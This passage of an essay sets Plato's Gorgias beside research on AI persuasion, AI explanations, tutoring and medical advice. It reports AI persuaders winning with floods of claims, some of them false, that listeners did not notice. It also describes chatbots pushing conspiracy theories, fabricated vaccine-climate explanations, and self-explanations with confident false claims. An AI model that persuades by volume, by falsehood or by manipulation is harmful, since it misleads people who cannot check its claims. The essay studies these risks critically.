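*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. Unlike the experiments above, these made AI systems compete with people who were trying hard to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader and rated it again. Other people discussed a neutral subject with an AI system, so the experimenters could subtract any change that had nothing to do with persuasion.

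The human persuaders included champions of international debating competitions, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and ordinary people, including some who had done well in an earlier persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win a prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved listeners | AI's lead in points |
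|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then used more facts, but their improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments was clearly better than the AI systems.

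In a fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years.

In Gorgias's terms, the AI systems were competing with other orators. Debaters and canvassers practise persuading people on many subjects, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not recruit them for their knowledge of the policies. The results therefore show that an AI system can beat skilled speakers at written persuasion, but not that it can beat a doctor on medicine, or that a speaker who knows less can beat one who knows more.

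The AI systems' lead over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information they gave. Earlier research had found that giving information was the most effective strategy for AI persuaders, so the experimenters had told the AI systems to use it. The systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

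Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted very well how far listeners' views would shift, better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

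A listener may therefore feel she has been taught when she has only heard many claims, some of them false. Socrates described the orator's skill as a way of appearing to know, and rapidly listing apparent facts would be one way to do that. We can't tell from the experiments exactly why making many claims persuades people. More claims may give each listener a better chance of hearing the one that matters to her, or she may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

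Policies do not have right answers that everyone accepts, so these experiments cannot measure whether people moved towards the truth. They can only compare how far people moved with how accurate the claims were. Some AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). This is weak evidence about Socrates' claim that an orator fails among people who know, because 5.4 points is still a large lead and none of these listeners had to be an expert.

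Most of the change did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the listeners again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Socrates thought that belief tends to change while knowledge stays, and these results seem to support his claim about belief. But brief persuasion can still have lasting consequences, because an assembly votes on the day of the speech and a donor usually cannot get the money back.

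### Persuading people towards true beliefs

An AI system that convinces people is dangerous mainly when it is wrong. In the invented example, people who relied on a system that was right 90% of the time judged better after reading its explanations, though they had learned nothing about how to spot its mistakes. Participants in real experiments often did worse when they rejected the system's answers. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people would have been right more often if they had always accepted the system's answer. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

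An AI system may also have better medical information than the doctor it disagrees with. Shekar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3, beat the passing score on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. Exam questions include the relevant facts about the patient, which a doctor has to find out by asking and examining. Still, a system like this is very different from an orator who has never studied medicine. If a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs and an AI system warns the patient about it, the patient would be foolish to ignore the warning just because it was persuasive.

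As Jones and Bergen report, Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They attributed this partly to the amount of text the model was trained on. Believers often hold an unusual version of a theory, and the model could respond to that version even if their friends and relatives had never heard of it.

Because of one trial, for example, a man might believe that a vaccine is unsafe. His doctor has ten minutes to see him and does not recognise the trial. An AI system might be able to tell him what the trial found, how many people took part and why later researchers reached a different conclusion. He still has to trust the system about these facts, so he may end up with belief rather than knowledge. But his new belief is true, and he can give his doctor the reasons for it and ask about them.

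Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Socrates' division does not separate these, since the man who hears about the trial and a man who goes to the vaccination clinic because a story frightened him may both believe without knowing. The difference matters because the first man can change his mind if he finds out that a reason he was given is false. Jones and Bergen admit that the line is often unclear. A speaker who chooses only the facts that support his case is giving reasons, but he may be counting on listeners not to ask what he left out.

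When Gorgias persuaded his brother's patients, someone else had to know which treatment was right, and the same objection applies to this defence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to reject them. Danry and colleagues describe how a system could support the false claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change by naming two real manufacturing processes and wrongly saying that they release large amounts of greenhouse gas. A reader who did not know these processes would have trouble telling this explanation from the honest account of the trial.

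So the case for persuasive AI depends on how accurate the system is on the question at hand. If it has done well in independent tests, a patient has reason to believe it, and an explanation that overcomes her fear may do her good. The explanation can't give her that reason, since people also find explanations of wrong answers convincing. She needs test results for her kind of question, because a system that does well on common drugs may do badly on rare ones while writing about both in the same confident style.

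### The AI system and the orator

The comparison with the orator works best from the listener's side. Like Gorgias, a chatbot takes questions on any subject, and in both cases the listener lacks the knowledge to check the answer and may judge it by how it sounds. Orchard and Lodoen (2026), in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*, argue that the way chatbots present information also persuades people. The text appears almost at once, with no visible author, and has an "aura of expertise". Users no longer have to compare several sources, so they miss the practice in judging them. Orchard and Lodoen did not test this experimentally, but it fits with the difficulty listeners had in noticing inaccurate claims.

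The comparison works less well for the speaker. Socrates' argument depends on the orator knowing no medicine, while a language model has at least been trained on a great deal of medical writing. Jones and Bergen explain that philosophers disagree about whether such a model can have beliefs, so it may be wrong to say that it knows medicine. But for a patient, the reliability of its answers is what matters. Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were right, but people who saw only the explanations could make little use of that information. An ignorant orator has no such information to pass on, so these systems are more like a doctor who doubts a diagnosis but states it in the same tone as any other.

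Gorgias's defence of the boxing trainer also fits AI companies badly, because a trainer doesn't control how the boxer fights, while a company that trains an AI system can decide which positions the system will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give the company influence over public opinion even if everybody had equal access to it.

An AI system also works in different circumstances from the orator. The orator has little time to address a large crowd, while the AI system talks to one person, who can ask it to go back over a step, object to a premise or return the next day. It could ask her to explain the reason in her own words and find out where she has gone wrong, as the arithmetic teacher could with a single pupil. If it leaves her with belief and no knowledge, a time limit like the orator's is not the reason.

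## Whether AI explanations teach

A chatbot tells a man with a cold not to take antibiotics, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act only on bacteria. He finds this convincing and throws away some old tablets. Someone would have to test him to find out whether the chatbot taught him anything, since he would have done the same if it had merely persuaded him.

If someone has learned from a chatbot why antibiotics don't cure colds, he should be able to work out without it that they won't cure flu, once he hears that a virus causes flu too. He should reject a faulty explanation, such as that antibiotics cure a cold if the dose is high enough. If someone asks why a doctor gave his sister antibiotics after a cold, he should be able to answer that she may have caught a bacterial infection as well. AI researchers often test instead whether he can predict the chatbot's answer about flu, which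 is easy to mark because they can ask the chatbot.

### Predicting the system's answers

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare an AI system with a committee that decides who gets into a university. A future applicant can study past applications and the committee's decisions on them. If the committee also gives good reasons, he should become better at predicting its decisions on applications he has not seen. They call the committee the teacher and the applicant the student, and either can be a person or a machine. The value of the explanations is then

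*A*(student who learned with explanations) − *A*(student who learned without them)

where *A* is the share of new cases on which the student's prediction matches the teacher's answer.

The student sees explanations while learning but not during the test, because an explanation shown then could give the answer away even if it taught nothing. Suppose a system that classifies film reviews always highlights the first word when it judges a review favourable and the second word when it judges one unfavourable. A student who noticed this could predict every verdict without learning what the system looks for.

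Pruthi and colleagues tried the test on 30 people. Each person studied 40 film reviews, shown with an AI system's verdicts and with words highlighted as explanations, then predicted its verdicts on 20 more reviews without highlighting. The experimenters included many reviews that the system had judged wrongly, so that people could not score well just by judging the reviews themselves. People who had seen words chosen by two real explanation methods were right 68% and 69% of the time, compared with 75% for those who had seen randomly chosen words. The differences were not statistically significant. The experiment found no evidence that the explanations helped people learn to predict the system's verdicts, though it was small enough to have missed a modest benefit.

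Highlighted words do not state a reason. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested explanations in sentences, using a measure called counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The question about penguins is a counterfactual, meaning a changed version of the original. Some changed questions have nothing to do with the explanation, so the experimenters leave those out and calculate

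precision = (changed questions where the reader's prediction matches the model's answer) ÷ (changed questions that the explanation seems to settle)

In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because, for religious reasons, people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said the opposite. On yes-or-no questions like these, precision averaged about 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

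Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.01, where 1 is perfect). A developer who rewards a model for plausible explanations therefore has no reason to expect those explanations to help people predict the model.

### Results with newer explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer changed versions of questions. The volunteers made one prediction after seeing GPT-4's answer to the original question, and another later, when they could see its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

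Hong and Roth count this as a modest improvement, but with 700 predictions at each stage, it could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may also have come from seeing the questions a second time. The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. They sometimes went wrong when an explanation contained a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the next answer. For example, one volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

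When AI models made the predictions, the same kind of explanation helped much more. Average accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger of two AI judges and about 30 for the weaker. The judges could decline to guess, so the explanations may have raised accuracy partly just by making them more willing to answer.

Other studies with AI predictors disagree about whether explanations help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves improved predictions for every model it evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no improvement from ordinary explanations, across five predictors of very different strength. It then tested models trained to explain their behaviour. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false. The two studies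 used different tasks, which may account for the disagreement.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that having a model rewrite a piece of evidence as fluent prose barely improved predictions. A plain sentence that pointed to the relevant evidence helped considerably more. Fluency may still help a speaker persuade people, so a developer could make an explanation more convincing without making it more informative.

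These results with AI predictors don't show how well people would do. According to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), AI predictors "can bypass explanations", and a predictor that did so could succeed where a human reader failed. In Hong and Roth's experiment, where each question had two possible answers, the AI judge made the same prediction as the human volunteers only about 60% of the time.

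### Knowing the speaker and knowing the subject

If the model's answer in the bird example were indeed that penguins can fly, the explanation would pass the prediction test, but a reader who believed that answer would have learned something false about birds. Similarly, a pupil who could predict everything Gorgias would say about fevers would know Gorgias very well but might still know no medicine.

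When a system is reliable, knowing what it will answer is closer to knowing the right answer. Suppose a system answers 90% of yes-or-no medical questions correctly, and a patient can predict its answers 90% of the time. If she uses her predictions as her own answers, she will be right on between 80% of the questions, if all her failed predictions are on questions the system gets right, and 100%, if they are all on questions it gets wrong. But she may have learned to predict the answers from which words in a question tend to go with which answer, as the child in Plato's spelling lesson could write one name without knowing its syllables.

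Being able to predict a system still helps her decide when to trust it. If she learns that it usually gets drug doses for children wrong, she has a good reason not to follow it there. But that is knowledge about the speaker, and Socrates wanted a taught person to know the subject, so a better test of teaching is whether she can solve new problems herself.

### School mathematics with and without answers

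In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students. The students were in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey and had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another with GPT Tutor, which gave hints without giving away the answer, and a third without AI. All three groups later took a test without AI.

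| AI system used in practice | Practice results, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students did better in practice with either system, but those who used GPT Base learned less than those who had worked alone, so a school could not have judged the systems' teaching by practice results alone. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor, whose users did best in practice, largely prevented this harm, but as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* points out, its users did no better on the test than students who had practised without AI.

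This experiment tested access to a chatbot, which is not quite the same as testing explanations. A student who copies an answer without reading the reasons learns nothing from them, however good they are. In another experiment, AI-written help did teach people mathematics. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a learning gain of 17% among people given hints written by ChatGPT, against 1.85% among those given no help. The whole study had 274 participants, and the hints were not clearly better or worse than those written by human tutors. Unlike the Turkish students, these participants could not get a chatbot to do the next exercise for them.

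Reviews of many experiments are mildly favourable to AI in education. *The calculator analogy* describes four large reviews from 2025, all of which found generally positive effects on learning, with important caveats. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials in which language models gave students personalised help with theoretical knowledge. The average benefit was 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student above roughly 70% of those without the help.

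However, the results varied so much that the reviewers estimated a new study could find anything from a large harm (−0.81) to a very large benefit (1.88), and they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The effect probably depends more on how teachers use a system than on whether they use one.

### Summaries and web searches

The students who let GPT Base do their exercises missed out on practice. People who ask a chatbot to summarise a topic may also miss out, since they no longer have to find the sources and put them together. Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* describes experiments she ran with Jin Ho Yun to test this. Their abstract, reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned from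 AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary web search, even when the core facts were the same.

Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 other people rated it without knowing how the writers had found their information. The raters found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

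Melumad and Yun's explanation fits Nawar's view that people gain knowledge by using their own abilities. But the ratings are a doubtful measure of knowledge. They show that people who had searched the web wrote more convincing advice, and Socrates would ask whether those people could also solve a problem that neither the summary nor the websites had mentioned. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that the participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was. Someone about to spend her own money based on what she learns might read a summary more carefully or check its sources.

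### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play better than any human, to give lessons to four of the world's best players. They looked for ideas that the program used and people did not by searching its internal calculations for patterns that explained why it chose one line of play over another. They kept a pattern only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones, and if positions illustrating it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero play better in other positions of the same kind.

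Each grandmaster then tried to solve chess puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. Next he saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally he tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
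| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from matching AlphaZero's choice on 25% of the puzzles to matching it on 47%. This is a stricter test than most AI explanations have faced, because the puzzles were new and the grandmasters solved them without AlphaZero's help. Formally it tests prediction, but AlphaZero plays far better than the grandmasters do, so learning to match it in a difficult position usually means learning to find a better move.

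One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the opposing king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. A player who remembered only that AlphaZero often sacrifices queens would therefore do worse than before.

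Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had only four participants, the new puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The players did worse after the lesson on two of the 13 ideas.

AlphaZero gave no reasons in words. The grandmasters worked out what they could from its moves, as the pupil in the arithmetic lesson could learn from the counters. They could do so because they already knew an enormous amount about chess. A beginner would have had no idea what the same moves were for, so the experiment is evidence that an AI system can teach experts, but little evidence about the non-experts in Gorgias's crowd.

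### People with symptoms

Non-experts did much worse in an experiment on medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of patients' symptoms. Participants had to decide what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some could talk to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand.

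The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the experimenters gave them the full descriptions directly, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These people were significantly worse at identifying relevant conditions than people without the models, and no better at choosing what to do.

Part of the trouble was that participants left out important information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found such gaps in the opening message of 16. Some people added the missing information later, but others never did. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when tested alone.

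The participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. The participants' final lists were shorter, and 38.7% of the conditions on them were right. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have done almost as well. The task was close to a direct test of whether people can reject a faulty suggestion, and most participants evidently could not. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

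In Gorgias's contest, an orator speaks better than a doctor who knows what is wrong, so the crowd rejects the doctor. Here nobody was competing with the models, but people still missed much of the information the models could have given them. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But more medical knowledge would not have solved the problem, because the older models already named a relevant condition almost every time they had the full description. AI-simulated patients also got better results than the real participants, so a company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients could have missed the failure.

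### Feeling that one understands

The evidence suggests that people are poor judges of whether an explanation has taught them something. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI in the Turkish experiment, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on tests than those who used traditional methods.

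People who rate their own understanding usually do it right after reading, when the explanation is still in front of them or fresh in their minds. Each sentence makes sense and seems to follow from the one before. The man with the cold can follow every word about viruses and bacteria, but he cannot notice that he is missing something he has never thought about, such as the fact that a cold can lead to a bacterial infection. He discovers the gap only when somebody asks about his sister.

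A smooth explanation may make this harder to notice, because it can leave out facts without any sign that they are missing. A confusing explanation that omits the same facts at least leaves the reader with questions, and he may look up the answers. A clear explanation can still teach. The teacher with the counters was clear, and she gave her pupil something he could try on other numbers to see whether he had understood.

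Plato's characters make the same mistake about themselves. Gorgias is confident that he can say what rhetoric is, and Theaetetus is satisfied with several definitions of knowledge, until Socrates' questions reveal problems they had not noticed. A listener's sense that he understands is therefore a reason to test him, and by itself it is weak evidence that he would pass.

### An AI system that asks the questions

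An AI system that questions one person at a time, for as long as necessary, removes both obstacles Socrates named at 455a, the short time and the large crowd. It could ask the man with the cold about flu, and then about sore throats. If he answered that antibiotics never help a sore throat, his answer would show a misunderstanding, because bacteria cause some sore throats, and the system could go back over that point with him.

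Removing the two obstacles does not seem to be enough. The participants in the symptom experiment each had a model to themselves and no short time limit, and most still gave wrong answers. They led the conversation, and several asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could come from stress, which kept the model from raising other possibilities. Someone who does not know a subject is likely to struggle to decide what to ask about it. In Plato's dialogues, by contrast, Socrates asks the questions and the learner has to answer.

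Developers can make a chatbot do this. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) wrote instructions that made GPT-4 lead high school students through their English homework, and they report in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* that this can help students learn. GPT Tutor's hints also left the student to find the answer, but its users did no better on the later test than those who had practised alone. Withholding the answer keeps a student working, but it does not guarantee that the system identifies what he has misunderstood. Good exercises may provide much of the same benefit without a chatbot.

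A better model is not necessarily a better teacher. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review of experiments with university students, found no reliable difference in learning between model versions, although GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. Today's models are far stronger than both, and a difference may appear in subjects where the older models often made mistakes.

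An AI questioner also has to be right. If it works from the false claim that antibiotics cure flu, it will keep correcting a man who says they do not until he agrees. He might then be able to defend his false belief against most of his friends, and the long private conversation would have made him harder to talk out of it. Nobody would have taught him anything in Socrates' sense, since knowledge cannot be false. Someone other than the system therefore has to mark the final test, as the doctors did in the symptom experiment.

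If someone must have seen a fight to know who struck first, the jurors cannot find out through more questioning. But questioning might teach them how often witnesses mistake one man for another, which would help them judge the testimony.

The listener also has to want to learn. The Turkish students had exercises to finish, and GPT Base let them finish faster. A man with a cold who asks about antibiotics probably only wants to know whether to take them. If one chatbot replies with ten minutes of questions about bacteria and another tells him not to take them and gives a convincing reason, he is likely to use the second one next time.
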